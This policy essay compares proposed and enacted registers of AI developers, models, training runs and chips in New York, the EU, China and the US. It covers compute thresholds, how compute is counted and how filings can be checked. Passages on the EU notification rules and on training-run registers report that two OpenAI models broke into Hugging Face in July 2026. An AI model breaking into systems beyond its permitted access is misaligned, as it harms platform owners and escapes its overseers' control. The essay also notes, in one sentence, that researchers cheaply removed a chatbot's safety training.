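| Model family | 1, or 2 if the distilled model counts separately | 1 | Following the developer's most capable work |
| Version | 8 | 1 | Finding out which model was running when something went wrong |
| Deployed system | 32 | 31 | Seeing where people encounter AI and for what purpose |

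An investigator who wants to know why the medical version gave a dangerous answer needs the version number, while an official who has just heard about a break-in at the developer needs only a phone number.

Registering models in more detailed units means more forms. OpenAI released GPT-3 as a family of eight models in 2020, and McKernon and colleagues put the number under that name at more than 50 by 2024. As a compromise, they point to drug registration, where the US Food and Drug Administration lets one entry cover several strengths of the same medicine but requires a separate entry for a version that enters the body by another route.

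Distilled models are harder to classify by training compute. If a large model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and a small model distilled from it took a hundredth of that, the small one falls below most legal thresholds, even though it may have much of the large one's ability. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act expressly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing. The final text doesn't mention distillation.

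It is also hard to decide when a model changed by someone other than its developer counts as a new model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines offer indicative criteria but no fixed method, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. The main criterion is whether the change took more than a third of the original training compute. Few modifications come close. In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200, which made it a very different product but not a new model by this test. A report in a series from the European Commission (2025) proposes looking at changes in behaviour instead. The $200 modification would then count as a new model, but someone would have to test both models and decide how much change is enough.

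### The 2024 proposal for a model registry

McKernon and colleagues chose the model family as their main unit. Under their proposal, a developer would register a model before giving the public access to it. A model would qualify if it passed any of several thresholds, such as 10^26 operations of training compute, 10^14 tokens of training data or 10^12 parameters active at a time. They used a public catalogue from the research group Epoch AI to set these thresholds just above the levels of models at the time. For models that specialise in fields such as biology or cyberattacks, they suggested a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

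The form would ask for the developer's identity, the model's size and purpose, the data and hardware used to build it, and how the developer protects it from theft and monitors it after release. It would also ask for the results of any safety tests the developer had run, but would not require any testing. This keeps the burden on developers low, but it also means that those who test less have less to disclose.

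McKernon and colleagues considered registering models during development, as drugs are registered before clinical trials. They decided against it for now because early entries would be less reliable and many would describe models that never reach the public. They also rejected quarterly updates, which the US Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024, in favour of confirming or correcting each entry twice a year.

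Within a family, a new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the most capable existing version by, say, 20 per cent in size, compute, training data or a measured dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer would just add the new version's name. Read literally, this rule has a loophole. Suppose a developer releases five successive versions, each with 15 per cent more training compute than the last. None passes the threshold, so the full entry still describes the original even though the fifth version has about twice its compute (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01). The office could close the loophole by comparing each version with the last one that had a full entry. The second new version would then need a full entry, because it has about 32 per cent more compute than the original (1.15² ≈ 1.32).

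Developers would also be tempted to put all their models into one family. To discourage this, the proposal would hold every version in a family to the strictest requirement that applies to any of them. A model released more than two years after the family's first entry would have to start a new family.

### Making customers check

McKernon and colleagues' proposal relies mainly on requiring businesses to use only registered models, with fines as a secondary means of enforcement. Businesses that used unregistered models would face fines that rise with their turnover. McKernon and colleagues compare this requirement to the one that American pharmacies check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. They would give businesses 6 to 12 months to prepare, and would focus enforcement on companies that build AI into phones, search engines and other software, because they consider prosecuting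 individual users a poor use of public money.

A business could look up a model in a public portal or check its digital certificate. If it finds nothing, the model may simply be too small to need an entry, and a customer can't check this because it can't measure how much compute went into someone else's model. The proposal relies on developers to guarantee to large clients that a model is either registered or exempt. An office could make this easier by letting developers file a one-line declaration that a model is below the thresholds, so that a missing entry would be a clear warning.

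This would give a developer with business customers a strong reason to register, but it wouldn't affect a developer that keeps its best model in-house. Because the entries are confidential, only the registry's staff could challenge a false figure.

### New York's register of developers

New York chose the simplest unit to register, the developer. From 1 January 2027, section 1428 of the New York State Senate's text bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement includes names, contacts and owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the past five years, while a publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 per cent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change or a model gets a new owner.

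The fine for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. A full year of fines comes to $365,000. That is 0.073 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold where the duty begins, and less than 0.002 per cent for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A fine of 1 per cent of revenue, the sort of penalty McKernon and colleagues had in mind, would cost these two companies $5 million and $200 million.

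The attorney general can sue for larger sums, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* interprets these penalties as also covering a missing disclosure statement. Even so, a first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of the smallest covered company's revenue.

Nobody outside the state government has to enforce New York's ban on operating without a statement, and the penalties that section 1428 attaches to it are all financial. Customers and compute providers are free to deal with an unregistered developer. By contrast, the EU's rule on Legal Entity Identifiers made investment firms turn away clients without one. New York will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but buyers have no duty to check it.

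Registrants must also share the cost of the office. Developers who are put off by this can't count on avoiding it by staying unregistered, because they can be made to pay their share as well as the fine. Sharing the cost may also help with enforcement, since it gives registrants a small reason to report a missing competitor, which few registries do. Suppose the office costs $5 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, paying $500,000 each. If an eleventh joins, the others each save about $45,000.

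Coverage should still be high, since a large developer that refused to file a page of mostly public facts would gain little and attract a lot of attention. But a developer doesn't have to register if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, is below $500 million, although it must still report serious incidents. A start-up could therefore raise billions of dollars and train a very large model before it has sold anything, without having to register.

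Officials can check names and addresses against company records, but ownership is harder to check, for the reasons Companies House discovered. The office is also new and small. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the attorney general's enforcement unit was still hiring in November, according to EconoTimes.

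The statement will mostly help officials reach the right person quickly. Large developers must separately send the office confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries, normally due every three months, are more informative than the statement, and officials could learn from them about models that no release-based register would include. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending such reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

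The register's future also depends on the federal government. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies have less reason to comply with a duty they think may not last, as the history of the Corporate Transparency Act shows.

### The EU's register of high-risk systems

Each entry in the EU's database of high-risk AI covers one deployed system, so if 40 companies build recruitment tools on one model, there should be 40 entries. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business news service Yicai, that the December 2027 deadline is for stand-alone systems and that the rules for AI inside regulated products apply only from 2 August 2028.

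A company can conclude that its system is exempt even though it works in a listed field such as recruitment, for example by arguing that the software only performs a narrow procedural task. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the requirement to register these exempt systems, but the final amendments of 2026, known as the digital omnibus, kept it.

The small requirement to register exemptions greatly increases what officials can find out. Suppose a country has 1,000 recruitment tools, each made by a different company. 400 companies register theirs as high-risk, 500 claim an exemption and 100 ignore the law. If the database includes the exemptions, an official with a list of all the tools can narrow the search to the 100 companies that ignored the law. Without the exemptions, 600 tools would be missing, and the official couldn't tell which of their makers had considered whether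 the tool was high-risk. Investigators can also look for suspicious patterns, such as one company claiming an exemption for a type of product that all its competitors register as high-risk.

Companies gain little from registering a system as exempt, and doing so mainly gives officials a chance to disagree. Companies that sell high-risk systems to government have a better reason to register, because the AI Act forbids public authorities to use a system that they find is missing from the database. Private buyers have no such duty, so an employer or bank could buy an unregistered tool without noticing.

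Checking falls largely to national authorities, and many aren't ready. 高 reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance, which were due by August 2025. The delay to 2027 gives the others time to catch up, but it also means there is no evidence yet on coverage or use.

### Notifying the Commission about the largest models

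For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU instead requires a notification for each model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the initial threshold as 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider, usually the developer, to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue in the same notification that the model doesn't pose a "systemic risk", the legal term for large-scale harm across the EU.

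The "will pass it" rule matters because it can cover a model that is still in training. A company that plans a run of 5 × 10^25 operations knows well before the end that it will pass the threshold. McKernon's team would have waited until the model's release to include it.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets (text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). It is unclear whether the Commission has done so. Until customers and outside researchers know where to find such a list, customers can't check whether a model is on it and researchers can't point out what is missing.

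Developers have a strong reason to notify. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with a turnover of $500 million, 3 per cent is $15 million, about 41 times what New York's daily fines would add up to in a year. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

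Others can also report missing or misleading notifications to the AI Office, which has one channel for public complaints, another for companies that build on a provider's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. Employees are probably the best source on a model that its developer has never released.

A notification gives officials little information about how a model will behave. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Officials need to know that a model exists, but they also need prompt incident reports that they can match to a particular version of it.

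### China's filings

China's registers have filled because, in practice, companies must file before opening a chatbot to the public. The older algorithm registry, which covers services that can influence public opinion, is less demanding. McKernon and colleagues note that companies file basic details and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. The first public list, in August 2022, had 30 algorithms.

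Generative AI services have faced a stricter process since August 2023. The company submits a safety assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. That office reviews the assessment and passes it to the national office. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand and find at least 96 per cent acceptable. On a sample of 1,000 test questions, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers should be acceptable. The model should also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, many of which are political. Officials put their own questions to the model before they approve a filing.

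The regulator reported that 302 generative AI services had completed this process by the end of 2024, including 238 that year. Another 105 applications had used a simpler provincial procedure for products built on a model that already has a filing. This is a sensible way to handle the problem of units, since the regulator examines the underlying model once and only records the products that use it. Each product must display the model's name and filing number so that users can look up the model.

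Nobody publishes the number of services that should have filed, so we can't calculate a coverage rate from the 302 that did. Coverage is probably high for well-known chatbots, because an unregistered service that is open to the public is easy to spot. The rules exempt research and services that aren't offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train and use a powerful model in-house without filing. The tests also concentrate on forbidden content, so an entry is good evidence that a chatbot avoids certain subjects but much weaker evidence about, say, its ability to carry out a cyberattack.

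### Bills in the US Congress

Some American bills would penalise developers far more heavily for not cooperating with the government. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's. Over a year, the minimum fine would equal 73 per cent of the revenue of a developer with annual revenue of $500 million.

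That bill falls just short of a licensing scheme. Developers would have to hand over information and submit to testing, but wouldn't need an official to approve each model. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, Spangler reported. This rule governs conduct and needs neither registration nor a licence, but an agency enforcing it would soon want a list of the developers it covers.

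### Estimating how many models are missing

Independent catalogues make it possible to estimate a register's coverage without asking developers. Epoch AI collects published details of AI models and estimates training compute where developers don't disclose it. By June 2025 it had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above the EU's threshold. If the Commission's list contained 24 of 30 such models, it would cover 80 per cent of those publicly known.

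The two lists may count models differently. The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, while a catalogue may list each major release separately. A shortfall of six could mean that six models are missing or that the Commission has grouped some releases, so the office should match the names one by one and explain each difference.

Compute estimates are also rough. If they can be off by a factor of two in either direction, outsiders can't tell whether a model estimated at between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 operations is above the threshold. Neither Epoch nor anyone else can catalogue a model its developer has kept secret, so this method measures the share of known models on the register, which will usually be higher than the share of all models.

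### Whether a short list is worth keeping

A register that records only contact details is arguably unnecessary if only a handful of companies build frontier models, because officials could keep that list themselves. New York's register records little more than contact details, but its signed statements make companies legally responsible for what they say, and the contacts should stay current.

The case for a register is stronger when it lists models. The developer in the opening example is well known, but few outsiders could list its eight model versions or say which one a hospital uses. The number of models is also growing. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed New York's. A register is easier to set up while the list is short, and later officials can use the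 early entries for comparison.

### Firms or models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the law should focus on the companies that develop frontier AI. They suggested choosing companies by a measure such as spending on AI research. A company's security, internal controls and use of unreleased systems affect all its models. A rule based on the size of one training run may also not cover a small model that is as capable as a large one.

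Obligations such as protecting model weights make little sense when applied one model at a time. A test based on a company's spending would also cover start-ups with no revenue, which New York leaves out. But a customer who discovers a dangerous fault needs to know which products contain the faulty model, and an entry for the company wouldn't show this.

One register can cover both companies and models. A company would file its contacts and a description of its security once, then add a line for each model family and version. In the earlier example, that means one full entry and eight short lines. Officials could decide who must register based on the company and still trace an incident to a model.

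### From registration to licensing

Critics fear that registration will turn into a requirement for permission. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But they say it could later support policies such as licences, compulsory off-switches and, in extreme cases, orders to pause development. China's generative AI filings show that a procedure called a filing can work as a licence if officials test the product and can refuse to register it.

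New York's statute doesn't let the office judge whether a model is safe enough to register, but the office can decide what information the form requires and consider further reporting rules, so the burden could grow without a vote in the legislature. Legislators who don't want registration to turn into licensing can limit this risk by listing the permitted fields in the statute and requiring the office to accept any complete form within a few days. Introducing licences would then require a new law. This wouldn't satisfy people who oppose any list that could help future regulators, but the same objection applies to company registers and tax records.

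### Open-weight and foreign models

Removing a model from the register won't stop people from using copies of it once the developer has published its weights. The developer can still register the model before release, which at least records its origin. The entry could include a digital fingerprint of the file, so that a company can confirm that its copy is the registered one. But changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so it can't identify a modified copy. Websites that host models could ask uploaders for a registration number. That would catch ordinary users who upload unregistered models, but a determined user could share the file elsewhere.

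New York's law applies to models that operate in the state, and the EU's applies to models on its market, wherever the developer is based. But it is harder to collect a fine from a company with no office, staff or customers there. A duty on business users works better in this case because local courts can reach them. However, it could deny them a free and useful model because its developer failed to register.

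One way round this might be to follow the EU's chemicals law, under which firms that import a substance have to register it themselves. A business that wanted to use an unregistered foreign model could file an entry for it. The business would know the model's source, file size and intended use, but it could only guess at the training compute, and the original developer would have no duty to help.

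## Registers of training runs

If developers must register a model only when they release it, a company that keeps its best model in-house never has to file. A government can cover such models by requiring developers to report training runs instead. Officials then learn of a model before it exists, whether or not the developer ever sells it.

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role, according to the company's technical report. A register of released models would not have included it. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) therefore asks whether EU law covers models used only internally.

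McKernon and colleagues decided against registration during development partly because many entries would describe models that never reach the public. For anyone worried about in-house models, that is the main reason to want those entries. If a developer registers three runs and releases two models, officials can ask about the third, much as doctors can ask about a registered clinical trial that never reported results. The run may have failed, or the company may be using the model internally.

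An early entry can give the expected compute, the dates, the location and the security measures, but it can't describe what the model will be able to do. Knowing the security measures early is useful because the developer can still fix a weakness before there are any weights to steal.

### The American attempt

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing or planning to develop the most capable models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. In January 2024 the department sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. The survey couldn't reach developers that officials didn't know about, so in September the department proposed a standing rule that would require companies to report without being contacted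 first.

The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have required companies to email the department each quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out that quarter or planned for the next six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report them too. The department would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the weights and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws), to be answered within 30 days. It expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

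A company that reported once would have had to file for seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report. A developer that reported a run in April 2025 would have had to file until January 2027, so officials would have noticed if it stopped.

The quarterly timetable was a weakness because a company could finish a training run before its next filing was due. For example, a company that filed on 15 April could decide on 1 May to train a model, train it from 1 June to 5 July, and not have to file again until 15 July. Most large runs take longer to plan, but a company with its own chips could move that fast.

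President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. The scheme therefore produced a survey but no evidence on whether companies would have complied with regular reporting. No federal duty to report training runs has replaced it. New York's law applies to developers that have begun training, but its register does not list individual runs.

### Notice before training in the EU

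EU law comes closest to a working register of runs, because the two-week period for notifying the Commission can begin before training does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a developer should know that a model will pass 10^25 operations. Developers allocate chips before pre-training, the long first stage that builds a model's general abilities, so they should estimate the total number of operations before that stage starts. In the notification, they give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how they reached it.

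A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting operations, because its later work on the model adds to the same total. If a model takes 8 × 10^24 operations to train and each update adds 6 × 10^23, the fourth update takes the total past the threshold.

The two-week allowance for notifying the Commission could use up most of the advance warning of a training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, estimates that developers typically know a model will pass the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins. A developer that takes the full two weeks would then notify the Commission between a week before the start and a week after it. The study recommends a first notice when the developer settles its compute allocation, which it estimates happens three to four weeks before training, and fuller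 reports when training ends and when the model is final. Its two estimates of the lead time don't quite match, and both rest on the little that companies have disclosed about their planning.

A developer gains no legal advantage by not reporting a model, because its duties start when the model qualifies. The Commission can also classify the model itself and fine the developer, but only if it finds out about the model.

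It is less clear whether a developer must notify the Commission of a model it never intends to sell. The guidelines deal with companies that place models on the EU market, and the AI Act's definition leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Andrš argues that companies can't assume an in-house model is exempt. If in-house models do turn out to be exempt, the EU scheme will have the same gap as a register of released models.

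### Counting one run in two ways

The two formulas for training compute, one based on the model and the other on the hardware, should give roughly the same answer for the same run. Suppose a developer trains a model on 5 × 10^13 tokens, using 4 × 10^11 parameters for each token. (Many large models activate only some of their parameters at a time, and only the active ones count in the calculation.) The developer uses 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed.

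| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From the model | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| From the hardware | 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3 million seconds | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

Three million seconds is about 35 days. The first formula includes a 6 because each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model reads a token, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. The American proposal specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A developer that counted the pair as one would get 6 × 10^25 and conclude that it did not have to report the run.

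Comparing the two estimates can expose a false figure. Suppose the developer declares 2 × 10^13 tokens instead of 5 × 10^13. The first formula then gives 4.8 × 10^25, which is below 10^26. But if the developer also declares 100,000 chips for 35 days, those chips must have run at only 16 per cent of their maximum speed, which is low enough for an official to ask why. The developer would have to claim a 14-day run to make the filing consistent, and its electricity bills or its compute provider's invoices could contradict that claim.

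The comparison also catches honest mistakes. If an employee enters the model's total parameter count, 2 × 10^12, the first formula gives 6 × 10^26 operations, which would take the same chips 174 days. An official can also make a mistake, because many chips work about twice as fast at a lower numerical precision and the EU counts every operation equally whatever its precision. The form therefore has to ask which precision the developer used.

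An example in the European Commission's guidelines shows why a single method of estimating compute isn't enough. "Model H" has a billion parameters and took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s. Assuming that the chips ran at half their maximum speed, the Commission estimates that training took 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The formula based on parameters and tokens would give the same answer only if the developer had used about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other language model on the list. The chips may have run much more slowly than the Commission assumed, or may have spent time on work that the formula leaves out.

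Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates. The Commission lets them choose one, as long as they believe it is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold.

### What counts as training

Both formulas need a rule about which computations to include. The European Commission says developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

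| Work | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that update the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model | Yes, including examples the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or starts from | Yes |
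| Training the larger "parent" model used in distillation | No |
| Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), pre-training used about 99 per cent of training compute when governments first adopted thresholds, but by 2025 observers estimated that later stages, such as reinforcement learning, used 10 to 20 per cent. Counting the later stages can therefore decide whether a run is reportable. If pre-training takes 9 × 10^25 operations and later training makes up 15 per cent of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26, which would exceed a threshold of 10^26.

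A developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including the examples it discards. Suppose the model in the worked example writes 10^13 tokens of practice answers and the developer keeps the best tenth. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so the developer must count 8 × 10^24 operations for the whole batch, not just the 8 × 10^23 for the part it keeps. If it publishes the data, however, it need not count any of this compute. The Commission's reason is that nobody may be able to tell such data apart from other public text.

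The rules count compute differently depending on how a developer makes a small model from a large one. If the developer trims the large model and trains it further, the small model's total includes the compute used to train the original weights. That compute isn't counted if the developer distils the large model instead, so a developer that wants to stay below the threshold has a reason to choose distillation.

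Merging two models can produce one that exceeds the 10^26 threshold even when neither original does. If each took 6 × 10^25 operations, a model made by averaging their weights counts as 1.2 × 10^26.

Large runs also crash, and engineers restart them from the last saved copy. If the example run loses five days of work, its chips are busy for 40 days and the hardware estimate rises to about 1.4 × 10^26. The estimate from the model stays at 1.2 × 10^26 because the lost work didn't contribute to the finished model. Ball and Ramakrishnan list restarts among the questions a threshold law must settle. The Commission's general rule suggests leaving the lost work out, but its list of exceptions doesn't mention crashes. A short note in the filing would explain the difference between the two estimates.

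A register of runs can cover training that a register of hardware would miss, such as a run split between sites. The American proposal covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with fast connections between the machines. Two separate sites with 50,000 chips each would have been too small to report. The developer would still have had to report a run that used them together, because the run's total would have included the operations at both sites.

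A model that keeps learning from its users would be harder to fit into a register of training runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if all the compute used to run such a model counted as training, almost any popular model would eventually pass the threshold.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Some critics think training compute is the wrong test. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that its relationship with risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises that argument and adds evidence from newer systems. A developer can now make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at each question, which uses compute after training. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the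 model uses more compute on each answer. None of the thresholds in Ansari's review counts this compute.

OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, is the best-known example. It was much smaller than the leading models of the time but outperformed many of them in mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

By contrast, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in an earlier paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, that compute is the most suitable measure available for choosing which models deserve a closer look. It correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise treats thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to select models for closer attention. Even Ansari would keep them for that purpose.

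Hooker's objection to compute thresholds has less force against a register of runs than against safety rules that use the same threshold. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a rule that applies before training has to use something the developer already knows, such as planned compute or spending. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer spends a few hours filling in a form. Missing a small model that turns out to be dangerous is the more serious error, and Hooker is right that a compute threshold gives no protection against it. Choosing registrants by their spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, would bring in more of the relevant companies, but the register would still need a rule for which runs to list.

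The EU has dealt with part of the problem. In February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that the EU's threshold might miss reasoning models like o1 unless officials interpreted "training" very broadly. Five months later the Commission adopted a broad interpretation, but it still excludes the compute a model uses to answer customers.

Most of the political argument in Europe is about how high to set the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted only two public models above 10^26 operations in April 2025. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 81 models above that level and 165 above the EU's threshold. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would divide it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. Their data covered only notable models, so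 the forecasts are more likely too low than too high.

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The technology trade association CCIA called the current threshold outdated, according to Euronews (2025). Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 so officials could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

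Raising the threshold would make the workload manageable, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Each year developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Officials can raise the threshold and follow the largest runs if they mainly want to see what is coming, but not if they want to know about every model with a certain dangerous ability.

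A threshold could instead move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a threshold covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run to date would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer can't apply that rule without knowing the size of the largest run, which a rival may be keeping secret. The registry office would have to publish a figure for it at set dates, and could take that figure from its confidential entries.

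### Checking declared runs and finding hidden ones

A compute provider's records can show that a customer did not pass a threshold on its chips. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 30 days, and each can perform at most 10^15 operations per second. Even at full speed, the chips could perform only 5.2 × 10^25 operations in that time, so no run above 10^26 took place on them. The records are much weaker evidence that a large run did take place. A customer that rents 100,000 chips for 35 days may have trained one large model, trained 50 small ones, or answered questions from the public. It may also have rented more chips from another provider.

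Officials may not be able to get these records. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act authorizes the Commission to demand them, and expected some providers to resist in order to protect their customers' secrets.

The same study suggests looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. A developer that understated its compute would stand out, but so would one that had found a better algorithm. The comparison is an easy way to decide whom to question, but it only works for models that outsiders can test.

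To find undeclared training runs, Erben and colleagues propose that compute providers identify their largest customers, that regulators list the big clusters and their owners, and that the law protect whistleblowers. They conclude that, without new laws or international agreements, officials could probably verify only part of what goes on.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more direct method, based on training logs. From time to time, each chip would store a digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a log of the run, including the training data, the settings and a series of saved copies of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the developer for the log of the run that produced each one. They would then repeat short stretches of the training from one saved copy to check that the logged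 data led to the next.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine many chips. If a hidden run used 10,000 of a company's million chips and each of those 10,000 kept a fingerprint, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Repeating a thousandth of the run in the worked example would take 1,000 chips about three and a half days.

Such logs could confirm roughly how much compute a declared run used and which data went into it, but several parts of the idea remain unproven. Rounding makes the same calculation give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors would have to accept small mismatches, and a cheat might be able to hide changes within them. Nobody has proved that a convincing false log must take as much compute to produce as an honest one. The log would also contain the developer's most valuable secrets, so inspectors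 would need a secure place to examine it. Chips would need software that their owners couldn't alter, and inspectors would need a complete list of the chips, because they could never sample a chip missing from it.

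## Registers of AI chips and data centres

A complete list of AI chips is easier to compile than a list of models or training runs, because each chip is a single object in one place and nobody can copy it.

In a 2024 paper on computing power and AI governance, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues gave four reasons why hardware suits regulation. Outsiders can detect large computing sites, sellers can refuse to supply a particular buyer, anyone can count chips, and only a few companies make them. Before the 2024 US election, Convergence Analysis estimated that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips, so the US government could start a register with the cooperation of two or three companies.

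Leading AI chips are also practical to register because each has a serial number and costs tens of thousands of dollars. An entry that costs $10 to file adds about 0.03 per cent to the cost of a $30,000 chip.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws roughly 150 megawatts, including servers and cooling, so the electricity company and the planning office will know about it. An official could question an operator that declares only 20,000 chips at a site with a 150-megawatt supply, though the operator may have left room to grow. The EU's data centre database collects electricity figures but doesn't list individual chips.

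### From the factory to the scrapyard

Nvidia designs its chips, and a contract manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan makes them. A server builder mounts them, often eight to a machine, and sells the machines to a cloud company, an AI developer or a government. The owner may use the chips itself or rent them out by the hour. After some years it sells them second-hand or scraps them.

| Step | Who could file | What the report would add | Main weakness |
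|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The chip's designer | The serial number of every new chip | Leaves out chips sold before the register began |
| Assembly | The server builder | Which chips went into which server, and who bought it | Repairs move chips between servers |
| Installation | The owner | The site, and confirmation that the chips arrived | An owner may claim chips that are somewhere else |
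| Rental | The compute provider | Who uses the chips | Customers change quickly and may act for others |
| Resale | The seller and the buyer, separately | The new owner | Small dealers are hard to find |
| Scrap | The owner and the recycler | Which chips to stop counting | A working chip reported as scrap drops out of the register |

Renting a chip doesn't change its owner, so a register of owners could be accurate without showing who trains models on the chips. The compute provider has to record who does.

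Owners gain nothing by reporting that a chip has been scrapped, so a register can easily miss it. A register that never removes scrapped chips will overstate how much computing power exists. A separate report from the recycler would help confirm that a chip was destroyed, provided the recycler does not share in the profit from a false report.

### Three proposals

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 scheme for checking training runs included a directory of chip owners. The directory would record each chip's first owner when the chip left the factory, and later owners would report sales and losses. It would have to be nearly complete for the scheme's random inspections to work.

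Convergence Analysis had the more immediate aim of enforcing American export controls. It expected a US policy to combine registration by chip makers with reports of each later transfer, both filed with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Even an incomplete register could help with enforcement, since one missing shipment may be enough to start an investigation.

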